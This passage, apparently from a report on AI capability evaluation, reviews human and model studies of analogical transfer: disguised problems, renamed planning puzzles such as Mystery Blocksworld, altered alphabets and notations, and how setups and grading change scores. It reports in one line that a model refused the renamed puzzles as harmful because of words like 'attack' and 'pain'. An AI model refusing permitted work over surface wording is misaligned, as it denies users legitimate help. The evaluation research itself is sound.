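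### Comparing two stories

If people fail mainly because they don't notice the connection, the right training might help them notice it. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, had people read two stories, such as the one about the general and one about a fire chief who surrounds a blaze with people who all throw their buckets of water at once, and describe how the stories were alike. These people solved the radiation problem more often than people who read a single story, both before and after a hint. Those whose descriptions captured the idea of converging forces did best. Gick and Holyoak proposed that comparing the stories gives people a *schema*, a general description of the problem and its solution without the soldiers or the buckets, and that people facing a new problem can recall a schema more easily than a particular story.

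This benefit depended heavily on the conditions of the test. In *Context-dependent effects on analogical transfer* (1986), Spencer and Weisberg changed the setting between the stories and the problem, for instance by having a class instructor present the problem as a demonstration. Very few people then used the stories without a hint. The result was inconclusive because most participants had written poor comparisons.

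Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, first reproduced the benefit of comparing stories. With no break before the problem, 47 percent of students who compared two stories solved it without a hint, against 16 percent of those who read the same stories without comparing them. Other students spent half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study before seeing the problem. Their rates were 11 percent with comparison and 10 percent without, about what one would expect from people who had read no story. After a week, the rates were 7 and 6 percent. When the researchers told these students to use the stories, the total who solved the problem rose to 65 percent after half an hour and 42 percent after a week, so many students still remembered what they needed but had not thought to use it.

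Catrambone and Holyoak did find training whose effects lasted. Students read three stories and answered detailed questions about what the stories' goals, obstacles and methods had in common. The researchers also reworded the tumor problem to mention rays reaching the tumor "all at once", a feature it shared with the stories. A week later, 74 percent of 23 students solved it without a hint. The experiment had no untrained group, but usually fewer than about 10 percent of untrained students succeed.

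How people study a single story also matters. Needham and Begg (1991), in *Problem-oriented training promotes spontaneous analogical transfer*, gave 60 students five stories, each containing a puzzle and its solution. Half the students tried to explain why each solution worked, and half tried to memorize the story. An experimenter then explained the solution to everyone. When the students were given five new problems with the same structures, those who had tried to explain the solutions solved 90 percent, even though their own explanations had nearly always been wrong. Those who had tried to memorize the stories solved 69 percent. Both rates are far above Gick and Holyoak's, perhaps because everyone heard each solution explained and then got five matching problems in the same session.

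Whether people use what they know on a disguised problem therefore depends partly on how they learned it. An evaluator cannot predict whether a solver will use a method in an analogue task just from knowing that the solver has come across it.

### What reminds people of an earlier problem

*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) studied separately how people are reminded of something and how they judge whether the reminder is useful. The researchers had 30 students read 32 stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and in gratitude he promises never to shoot at hawks again.

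About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any old one that came to mind. Some of the new stories shared the structure of an old one but had different characters. For example, a country sells computers to a neighbor whose missiles have missed, and the neighbor promises not to attack again. Others had similar characters and events but a different plot. In one, an eagle donates feathers to a sportsman in return for his promise not to attack, and he then shoots her with a bolt that carries the feathers. A third set shared only the individual events, with different characters and a different plot. The students also rated each pair from 1 to 5 for how well one could draw conclusions about the second story from the first.

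| What the new story shared with the old one | Old story recalled | Rated soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Events and characters | 78 percent | 2.80 |
| Events and plot structure | 44 percent | 4.40 |
| Events only | 25 percent | 2.74 |

Similar characters helped people remember a story but barely raised their ratings of how sound the match was. A shared plot raised those ratings much more but helped recall less. The rating instructions had warned students against superficial resemblance, which could have produced this result, but Gentner and colleagues reached the same conclusion in later experiments without the warning. They also found that people could pick out the structural match when choosing between possible matches, so the students had not simply forgotten the plots.

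Gentner and colleagues also describe experiments by Mark Keane with the radiation problem itself. People who had earlier read a story about a surgeon recalled it much more often than people who had read about a general recalled theirs. Once they had both the story and the problem in front of them, the two groups worked out the solution equally well.

Removing hazardous content from a task also removes many of the surface features that would remind a solver of the relevant knowledge, and the new content may remind the solver of something irrelevant. In a 1988 study by Laura Novick, people worked through several mathematics problems and then tried a new one. One earlier problem had the same structure as the new one, and another looked similar but needed a different method. Stronger and weaker solvers both often thought of the misleading problem first, but the stronger ones were quicker to reject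 it. Needham and Begg report that the earlier problems helped the stronger solvers with the new one but made the weaker solvers do worse by leading them to use the wrong method.

This suggests that expertise helps people more in checking a remembered case than in recalling the right one. But according to Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, experts also become better at recalling cases that share only a structure, perhaps because technical terms help them store problems by type. Experts may therefore recognise a familiar problem with different content when beginners do not, so the miss rate on an analogue task may be lower among highly skilled solvers than among those who can only just do the target task.

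### Analogy outside the laboratory

Some researchers think these experiments underestimate how well people use analogies, because in everyday life people draw on personal experiences that matter to them rather than on stories written by a psychologist. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar found in 2000 that people produced many more analogies when they had to make a persuasive argument than when they had to remember earlier material.

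Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino replied in 2015 that people in such studies might be inventing analogies rather than remembering them. To test this, they asked participants to argue for a course of action in a situation that resembled one in a popular film they had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy percent used the film in their argument when the situation also looked like the film on the surface, compared with 30 percent when it shared only the structure.

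Gentner concludes that people rarely make such connections spontaneously without surface similarity. "Rarely" seems too strong for 30 percent, but the experiment shows that surface features matter for natural memories too. Gentner also points out that in ordinary life, things that look alike often work alike, so surface reminders are often useful. This may explain why people can do well with analogies in daily life but badly in the laboratory. An analogue task is closer to the laboratory case, because its designer keeps the structure and deliberately changes the surface.

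### Algebra and physics

The radiation experiments tested whether people would use a story they had just read. Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, studied the transfer of methods that students had learned from textbook chapters, working until they passed a test.

The algebra topic was arithmetic progressions, in which a quantity grows by the same amount at each step. The physics topic was motion in a straight line with constant acceleration. Two of the matched problems show the common structure:

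- A tree's diameter is 8 mm at the start of the first month and 56 mm at the end of the 24th. How much does it grow each month?
- A car's speed is 44 meters per second at the start of the first second and 55 at the end of the 11th. How much does it gain each second?

Solving either problem means dividing the total increase by the number of equal steps. The tree grows 2 mm a month, and the car gains 1 meter per second every second.

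Six able ninth-grade students studied the algebra chapter, and six others studied the physics chapter. The next day, each group received three problems from the subject it had not studied, with no mention of a connection.

| | Used the method they had learned | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| From algebra to physics | 72 percent | 94 percent |
| From physics to algebra | 10 percent | 94 percent |

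All six algebra students used their equations on at least one physics problem, and nothing they said suggested that they found the problems unfamiliar. Only one physics student connected her equations to an algebra problem, which was about a growing tree. She worked slowly, treating the tree's first diameter as a starting speed and its growth as acceleration, and said she had no proof that the formula would apply.

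Bassok and Holyoak attribute the difference to how schools teach the two subjects. Algebra students learn equations with neutral symbols and apply them to savings, metal rods and theater seats, so they learn that the content of a word problem seldom matters. Physics students learn symbols that stand for speed, time and acceleration, each with its own units. In terms of production rules, the physics students' rule requires a moving object, and a growing tree does not meet that condition. In a second experiment, students who had practiced algebra on only one kind of content, such as money, still recognized that the method applied to motion, so varied examples were not essential.

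An inability argument depends on transfer from the specialized target task to its neutral stand-in, and in that direction students almost never used the learned method. The physics students still solved the algebra problems with general methods they already had, such as adding the terms one at a time. On problems that asked for the sum of a series, this took them an average of 3.9 minutes, compared with 2.1 minutes for algebra students solving the matching physics problem with a formula. With hundreds of terms or a short time limit, many of the physics students might have failed. An evaluator who counted only correct answers would have seen no difference between the groups, while counting only uses of the learned method would have made nearly all the physics students appear incapable. Each group had six students, which is too few to put much weight on the exact percentages.

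### The Tower of Hanoi with different stories

Content can also make a problem harder when the solver has no earlier solution to remember. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and, in the version used here, three disks of different sizes. The solver moves one disk at a time between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

In the 1970s John Hayes and Herbert Simon wrote versions of this puzzle, called isomorphs, in which monsters hold globes. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) describes two of them. In one, three monsters of different sizes pass globes to each other until each has a globe of its own size. A monster with two globes may pass only the larger, and may not pass a globe to a monster that holds a larger one. In the other, the monsters keep their globes and change the globes' sizes, under equivalent restrictions.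 All versions have the same possible positions and the same shortest solution.

People took about twice as long to solve the version with changing sizes as the version with passing. In 1985, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested more versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the original with disks and pegs, which was the easiest.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference to working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. To check whether passing a globe is legal, a person may have to compare globes held by two monsters. To check a change of size, the person must imagine the new size before comparing. The extra step leaves less memory for planning ahead. At first, people made moves slowly and ended up no closer to the goal than when they started. Once practice had made the rules familiar, they finished within about a minute, at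 much the same speed in every version.

A person who fails one of the monster puzzles within a time limit may therefore still be able to solve the disk puzzle. Letting people practice the rules before they are scored would remove much of the gap. When an analogue task replaces familiar terms with an invented setting, part of the score will likewise reflect how hard the setting is to keep track of. The effect may differ in size in an AI model, since the explanation for people depends on a working memory that holds only about five items.

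### Failure without a hint

In several of the radiation experiments, the same people tried the problem before and after a hint, so we can estimate how often a test without a hint misses people who have the ability. The last column below shows the share of eventual solvers who failed before the hint. This is the miss rate if solving the problem with a hint counts as having the ability. The first row is from Gick and Holyoak's 1980 study, and the rest are from Catrambone and Holyoak.

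| Training and delay | Solved without a hint | Solved in total | Miss rate without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One story, no delay | 41 percent | 76 percent | 46 percent |
| Two stories, not compared, no delay | 16 percent | 74 percent | 79 percent |
| Two stories, compared, no delay | 47 percent | 68 percent | 31 percent |
| Two stories, half an hour of other work | 11 percent | 65 percent | 84 percent |
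| Three stories with detailed questions, one week | 74 percent | 91 percent | 19 percent |

These figures come from groups of 17 to 66 students, and they concern one problem and a solution the students had only recently read about. Someone who has used a method for years may notice more easily that it applies. A hint also makes the problem easier, so whether a test should include one depends on the target task. If users would rely on an AI model to identify the right method, its failure to do so limits what it can do for them. If a user could tell the model which method to try, the score after a hint is the relevant one, and giving such hints is part of good elicitation.

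Otherwise, failing a test without a hint is weak evidence that a solver lacks the ability. Suppose again that an evaluator starts with a 20 percent chance that a solver is capable, and that the false alarm rate is 10 percent. If the miss rate is 84 percent, as it was after half an hour of other work, a failed test lowers the estimate only to 19 percent. With the 19 percent miss rate in the last row, it would fall to 5 percent.

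## Experiments on models given the same problem with different content

Researchers test AI models much as psychologists tested people with the fortress and tumor problems. They take a problem that a model can solve, keep its structure, change the names, numbers, alphabet or format, and compare the scores. If the two versions really do have the same structure, a consistent drop in the score must come from the change in surface features.

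People given the radiation problem had to recall an earlier story and see that it applied. But in most experiments on models, the prompt states every rule of the altered problem, so the model doesn't have to recall anything and only needs to work with unfamiliar terms.

### A block puzzle with meaningless names

Blocksworld is a standard exercise in automated planning, the branch of computer science concerned with finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A hand must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving one block at a time and never picking up a block that has another on top. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, includes a version with the terms renamed, called Mystery Blocksworld.

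| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block from the table | Attack |
| Put a block down on the table | Succumb |
| Stack a block on another | Overcome |
| Take a block off another | Feast |
| The block has nothing on top of it | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand is holding the block | Pain |

In the ordinary puzzle, the hand can pick up a block if the block is on the table with nothing on top and the hand is empty. In the renamed puzzle, the solver can "attack" an object if Province and Planet are true of it and Harmony is true. The meanings of the names don't affect a computer program that searches for plans, so both versions are equally easy for it.

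*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ten early language models on 600 puzzles with three to five blocks, in ordinary and renamed versions. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 percent of the ordinary puzzles. Every model solved less than 5 percent of the renamed ones, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 59.3 percent to zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt the renamed puzzles on the grounds that answering would be harmful, presumably because they contained words like "attack" and "pain". Rewording a task to make it harmless can therefore cause refusals by accident, and counting those refusals as failures will underestimate the model's ability.

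The first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8 percent of the renamed ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues used random strings as names and a more formal prompt, o1-preview solved 37.3 percent, whereas earlier models had solved none. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found a similar drop on puzzles about delivering packages, from 94 to 52 percent.

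They also gave o1-preview 110 larger block puzzles that used the ordinary names and took at least 20 moves to solve, and it solved 23.6 percent. The extra length lowered o1-preview's score more than the new names did, so if a rewrite also makes a problem longer, researchers cannot tell how much of the drop comes from the change of content.

### Later reasoning models

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems, and they have since added newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including elevator control, planetary rovers and a box-pushing game. Some of their Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks. They then replaced every name in every task with a random string. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools.

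| Model | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12 percent |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6 percent |

The best conventional planning program in the study solved 234 tasks with 30 minutes allowed for each, so Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it even without meaningful names. The six models in the table rank in the same order on the ordinary and renamed versions. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues observed that scores on ordinary Blocksworld did not clearly predict scores on the renamed version, but nearly all the renamed scores were close to zero at that time.

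Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recognized some of the disguised problems. Google lets users see the model's reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found that the model regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone. If it had relied on remembering those domains, its score should have fallen more in the four it never identified. But the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 141 to 134 in the unidentified domains and from 104 to 97 in the identified ones.

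In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, 300 four-block puzzles under 15 sets of names. It solved 96 percent of the ordinary puzzles, but between 5 and 47 percent of the renamed ones, depending on the set. It did worst when the new names suggested a different coherent activity, such as gardening or a court case, and better when the names were unrelated to each other. This resembles the finding that a misleading reminder can be worse for people than no reminder, since words like "plant" and "harvest" already suggest which action follows which.

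An analogue task that sets a hazardous procedure in a believable harmless story resembles the gardening version, the kind of disguise that hid the most ability in QwQ-32B. An evaluator who tried only one set of names could have reported almost any score from 5 to 47 percent.

One of the 15 sets consisted of random strings. Given these, QwQ-32B recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated it back, and its working shrank from between 15,000 and 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 2,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included a version of Mystery Blocksworld. Random strings, which may look like the most thorough disguise, can also reveal that a well-known problem has been disguised.

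Accuracy falls gradually as more of the names change. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the actions and conditions in 40 Blocksworld puzzles. Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, solved 67.5 percent with none renamed, 62.5 percent with a quarter, 47.5 percent with half, 37.5 percent with three quarters and 40 percent with all of them. With only 40 puzzles, the small rise at the end means nothing, but the overall fall is probably real. The model failed by writing malformed actions or actions that the rules did not allow at that point, and it never refused.

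### From failed items to missed models

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 familiar items and 60 of the same items after renaming. If all 60 are among the 90 it solved before, it has lost 30 of the 90, or a third, which is the smallest possible loss. If the 60 include the 10 items it failed before, only 50 come from the original 90, so it has lost 40 of them, or 44 percent.

In general, if *a* is the share of familiar items solved and *b* the smaller share of renamed items solved, the share of solvable items lost lies between

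(*a* − *b*) / *a* and (1 − *b*) / *a*,

with an upper limit of 1.

The drops in the table above are these minimum figures. Counting each domain separately can raise the minimum, because gains in one domain then no longer offset losses in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 fewer tasks overall, but it solved 32 fewer in five domains and 13 more in two others. It therefore failed at least 20 percent of the tasks it had solved before, rather than at least 12 percent.

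Some of those failures are probably due to chance, since a model that solves a task half the time will often fail on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. To find out how many failures the new names caused, a researcher would also have to repeat the original tasks.

This figure is the share of *items* that one model fails, whereas the miss rate is the share of capable *models* that fail the whole test. How the two relate depends on the pass mark. The model that drops from 90 to 60 percent still passes if the pass mark is 50 percent, even though its score has fallen by a third. If the pass mark is 70 percent, the model fails and counts as a miss.

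The planning results can illustrate this if the ordinary tasks stand for the target and the renamed tasks for the analogue. Suppose a model is capable if it solves at least half of the ordinary tasks (180). GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro qualify. If the pass mark on the renamed tasks is also 180, GPT-5 fails with 152, and the test misses one of the three capable models. If the evaluator lowers the pass mark to 150, all three pass and the weaker models still fail, so the test classifies every model correctly.

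Three capable models are far too few to estimate a miss rate, and here the evaluator could choose the pass mark after seeing both sets of scores. When the target task is hazardous, the evaluator has only the analogue scores. An evaluator who uses the same pass mark for a disguised task as for the original assumes that the disguise doesn't lower the model's score. Evaluators can measure any drop on harmless pairs of tasks and lower the pass mark to allow for it.

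### Altered arithmetic and unfamiliar alphabets

Researchers have also tried this outside planning. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school mathematics problems into templates so that they could change the names and numbers automatically. Models' scores varied between versions of the same problem and tended to fall when the numbers changed. They fell much further when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. The extra sentence also makes the problem harder, because the solver must decide to ignore it.

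In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, also from 2024, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues instead changed a rule, for example by asking models to add in base 9 rather than base 10. The models did markedly worse on these unfamiliar variants. Critics took results like these as evidence that models repeat what they have memorized. The planning results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that, at least in planning, much of the weakness was specific to earlier models.

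The most direct comparison with people is in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026). The puzzles took the form "if *a b* changes to *a c*, what does *g h* change to?", where the expected answer is *g i*. Matching puzzles in the Greek alphabet tested near transfer, and others in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols tested far transfer. The participants were 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. Each model took the test about 55 times, with slightly varied items.

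| | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 percent | 91 percent | 89 percent |
| Children | 62 percent | 66 percent | 67 percent |
| GPT-4o | 85 percent | 63 percent | 48 percent |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 percent | 74 percent | 27 percent |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 percent | 62 percent | 46 percent |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 percent | 39 percent | 14 percent |

The people did equally well in all three alphabets, while every model got worse with each step away from Latin letters. By the item-level calculation, GPT-4o failed at least 44 percent of the symbol puzzles whose Latin counterparts it could solve.

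The children solved the Latin puzzles first, and the researchers then told them they would solve puzzles again with "secret code" letters. So the children did not have to notice the connection themselves, unlike people who got the radiation problem without a hint.

Stevenson and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately to find out why the models failed. Claude 3.5 could name the next or previous item about equally well in all three alphabets, but its scores on the puzzles still fell. The models had no trouble with rules that only required repeating a symbol, but they struggled with those that required going backward or skipping ahead in an unfamiliar order. Stevenson and colleagues concluded that the models could not build a working representation of a new alphabet on the spot.

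This conclusion is too strong, because the researchers limited each answer to 10 tokens. A child could look along the row of symbols and count before answering, while the models had no room to write out their working. The scoring also counted some defensible answers as errors. If *a b* changes to *a c c*, then *g h* could become *g i i*, or *g c c* if the rule is to replace the last letter with two *c*'s. Across the whole test, GPT-4o gave literal answers like *g c c* 13 percent of the time, and people never did.

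Before this study, other researchers had found that GPT models did much worse when the alphabet was shuffled, while people did not. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that GPT-4 could solve such problems if it could write and run a short program that numbered the letters. Stevenson and colleagues point out that children solve the puzzles quite differently. That difference matters for a theory of human-like reasoning, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should count an answer it reached by running code, provided real users would have the same tools.

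Newer models seem able to build the kind of representation that the 2024 models lacked. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured the patterns of internal activity for each renamed action in QwQ-32B. As the model worked through a puzzle, the patterns for the same action under different names became more alike until about 7,000 tokens into its reasoning, far more than a model limited to 10 tokens could produce.

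### Sound reasoning in an unfamiliar notation

A change of format can also hide ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, by Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), asked 24 models to write 400 logical proofs in a small formal language that would have been almost absent from their training data. The prompt described the whole language and gave examples. The researchers graded every proof with two checkers. The strict one rejected proofs with any error. The tolerant one repaired slips, such as a missing bracket or using the left half of a statement instead of the right, and rejected only proofs with real errors of logic.

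| Model | Strict checker | Tolerant checker | Sound proofs the strict checker rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 percent | 15 percent | 33 percent |
| o4-mini | 30 percent | 57 percent | 47 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 percent | 94 percent | 36 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 percent | 98 percent | 14 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 percent | 99 percent | 6 percent |

The last column is based on the assumptions that the tolerant score is the true level of ability and that every proof that passes the strict checker also passes the tolerant one. The strict score would badly underestimate the reasoning ability of most models in the middle of the range.

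Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe many of the slips as failures of near transfer, in Barnett and Ceci's sense. The new language has curly brackets, semicolons and other features that models have seen many times, so they should have handled it as easily as a driver handles a different make of car. But the slips may reflect too much transfer rather than too little. Models often wrote constructions that would be legal in a richer programming language but not in this one, much as a driver in an unfamiliar car turns on the wipers instead of the turn signal. Arkoudas and Batzoglou make a similar point when they say that models fail to suppress habits from their training.

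On either reading, tolerant grading would prevent many of the misses that an invented notation causes. If a user could easily correct small slips in the target task, the tolerant score is the better guide to risk. If the model would be acting alone and one slip would ruin the result, the strict score may be more accurate.

### How much the test setup can change

The way an evaluator runs a test can change a score even more than new names or a new notation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapted one.

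Both setups use the same games. On the standard setup, from one step to the next, the model keeps only the notes it selects. On the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the system condenses the record when it grows too long. The gap between setups was about 36 percentage points at the highest level of reasoning effort and about 60 points at the medium level, where Astra scored 38.6 percent on the standard setup and 98.4 percent on the adapted one. The adapted runs also cost less because the model did not have to repeat work.

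In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It reached 100 percent with the adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the earlier model's result to the setup. This is partly right, because the model would not have scored 99.9 percent without it. But according to ARC Prize, the setup gives the model no information about the games and only lets it keep its own work. Such a setup is also easy to obtain. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes a threefold improvement in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to two settings in OpenAI's ordinary service for developers. An inability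 argument should therefore use the adapted score, since someone who wanted to misuse the model could switch on the same settings.

Limits on output length have a similar effect, especially on altered problems. QwQ-32B used an average of about 3,600 tokens on ordinary Blocksworld puzzles and 16,200 on one renamed version. A limit of 5,000 tokens would leave many of the ordinary solutions intact and cut off most of the renamed ones, and an evaluator might wrongly attribute the resulting large drop to the new names alone. Debnath and colleagues allowed only 2,048 tokens per answer. Corrêa and colleagues set no limit of their own, but Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its maximum of 65,536 tokens on renamed tasks. Even its 6 percent drop may therefore be partly due to that limit.

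Tools could remove the effect of new names in planning. The planning program Fast Downward solved all 600 of the renamed puzzles that Valmeekam and colleagues used, in about a quarter of a second each. They note that ordinary language models are good at translating problems between formats, so even a model that plans poorly could pass a puzzle to such a program and return its answer.

If a model does well on familiar problems only because it has seen the answers, its score overstates its reasoning, and a lower score on the renamed version is more accurate. Researchers who study reasoning are therefore right to discount memorized answers. But these answers still count for an evaluator of dangerous abilities, because a model that has learned a hazardous procedure by rote could explain it to a user even if it failed a disguised version.

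### Hints and stronger models

Many people who had failed the radiation problem solved it after a hint. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 much more help by putting the full translation from Mystery Blocksworld back to ordinary Blocksworld in the prompt. GPT-4 still solved only 10 percent of the puzzles, compared with about 35 percent of the ordinary ones. Even with the translation, it failed at least about 70 percent of the puzzles that it could solve under their usual names.

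GPT-4 had the meaning of each word but still could not apply the translation consistently while planning. This failure resembles the monster versions of the Tower of Hanoi, where keeping track of the rules left people little capacity to plan, more than it resembles the radiation problem. Practice with the rules helped people, and reasoning models seem to improve by writing out their working at length.

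Experiments inside QwQ-32B support this explanation. Kharlapenko and colleagues copied the model's internal patterns for the renamed actions from late in successful solutions and inserted them early in its work on other puzzles. Accuracy rose from 33 percent to as much as 43 percent, still far short of the 96 percent it achieved with ordinary names. They also found that the model from which QwQ-32B was developed formed similar patterns when it processed QwQ-32B's written reasoning. The earlier model could already adapt to new names but didn't usually write enough to make use of this ability.

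A hint is therefore a poor way to check whether a model's failure is genuine, at least for models that write little before they answer. Giving models room to reason, memory of earlier steps and a tolerant grader has recovered more of their lost performance. Using a stronger model helped even more, as Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6 percent of its score on renamed tasks without a hint.

Disguising a task therefore hurts performance most in models that can only just do the original, and developers are most likely to make an inability argument about these models. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20 of the 360 planning tasks with ordinary names and none with random strings. GPT-5, released that August, solved 152 with random strings. A developer who had used only the renamed tasks would have seen no planning ability in the first model and a great deal in the next. Easier items would have given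 some warning, because GPT-4.1 solved 18 percent of the renamed four-block puzzles that Kharlapenko and colleagues used.

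## Training trials and field studies on people

People who practice a mental exercise for several weeks usually get better at it. Psychologists have run hundreds of trials to find out whether the practice also makes people better at anything else.

These trials measure training transfer, usually by comparing trained people with a control group. They show how far a skill is limited to the material people learned it on, but they do not test how well performance on one task predicts performance on another.

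### Working-memory and brain training

Working-memory training consists of exercises such as repeating longer and longer sequences of numbers. Its promoters hope that a better working memory will improve reasoning, attention and schoolwork. Companies sell similar exercises as "brain training". According to *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, a 2016 review of these products by Daniel Simons and colleagues found no convincing sign of far transfer. Another 2016 review, by Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues, found that working-memory training improved scores on memory tests but had little or no effect on tests of less closely related skills. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, by Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, pooled 50 studies of one commercial program and found effects close to zero on attention, intelligence, language and mathematics.

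Researchers usually report such results as an effect size, here Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average gain of the trained group − average gain of the control group) / standard deviation of scores before training

The full formula also includes a small correction for sample size. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the trained group gains 7.5 points and the control group gains 3. Then *g* is 4.5 / 15, or 0.30, and the average trained person scores higher than about 62 percent of the control group.

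A meta-analysis pools the results of many trials. Sala and colleagues pooled several meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. Besides working-memory training, they included video games, music lessons, chess lessons and "exergames", which combine mental and physical exercise. The last column below includes a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful trials more readily than unsuccessful ones.

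| Training and test | All control groups | Active control groups only | Active control groups, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training, memory tests (near) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training, other tests (far) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programs, far tests | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Gains on memory tests remained after every correction. They were larger in children without learning disabilities (0.49 by the last column's measure) than in adults (0.14). Sala and Gobet found in *Working memory training in typically developing children* that children gained more on memory tests that more closely resembled the training exercise.

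Even these gains may not mean that anyone's working memory improved. People with a large working memory tend to reason well, so if training had enlarged it, the trainees' reasoning should have improved too. Sala and colleagues therefore think the trainees only got better at one type of test.

### Why the control group matters

People often do better on a test the second time because they have seen it before, as some of Thorndike and Woodworth's participants did without any training. Children also keep learning at school during a trial. In *Evaluating the effects of inhibitory control training as a universal prevention strategy*, children who practiced holding back automatic responses improved in mathematics, but so did the control group, with no difference between the groups. Without a control group, the improvement would have looked like far transfer.

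A control group that does nothing accounts for gains from retesting and ordinary schooling. But people who train may also expect to improve, try harder on the final test or enjoy the researchers' attention. An *active* control group helps account for these effects by doing something else that is engaging and mentally demanding. Sala and colleagues did not count undemanding activities, such as watching videos, as active controls.

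Suppose trained people gain 6 points on a reasoning test with a standard deviation of 15. The effect size, *g*, is 0.20 if a control group that does nothing gains 3 points, but only 0.03 if an active control group gains 5.5 points. The trained group's results are the same in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know what the control group did can't interpret the effect size.

Comparing training with an active control underestimates its benefit if the control activity is also useful. Some video-game trials, for example, used brain-training programs as the control activity. If both groups improved equally, the games would appear to have no benefit. This problem is unlikely to hide much far transfer from working-memory training, because the average far-transfer effect was only 0.12 even when Sala and colleagues included trials with inactive controls.

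Most of the trials were also small, with a median of about 20 people per group. A trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which would be very large for a few weeks of exercises. Detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group. When small trials report a significant gain, their estimates therefore tend to be too large.

When Sala and colleagues pooled all the trials with active controls, without correcting for publication bias, the average far-transfer effect was 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. A large average benefit from these programs is therefore very unlikely, though a small one is possible. These uncorrected results are better evidence than the corrected ones, because the correction involved some judgment. When no estimate showed clear evidence of a benefit, they generally chose the one closest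 to zero. Their conclusion that a lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition" is too strong, both because it relies on that judgment and because they measured gains only right after training.

The dispute continues over music. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalyzes data from a later paper by Sala and Gobet and finds a significant effect of music lessons. Sala and Gobet had found no overall benefit in better-controlled studies. The reanalysis attributes their result partly to inconsistent treatment of near-transfer tests, which they had left out of some comparisons and kept in others.

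### Learning to program

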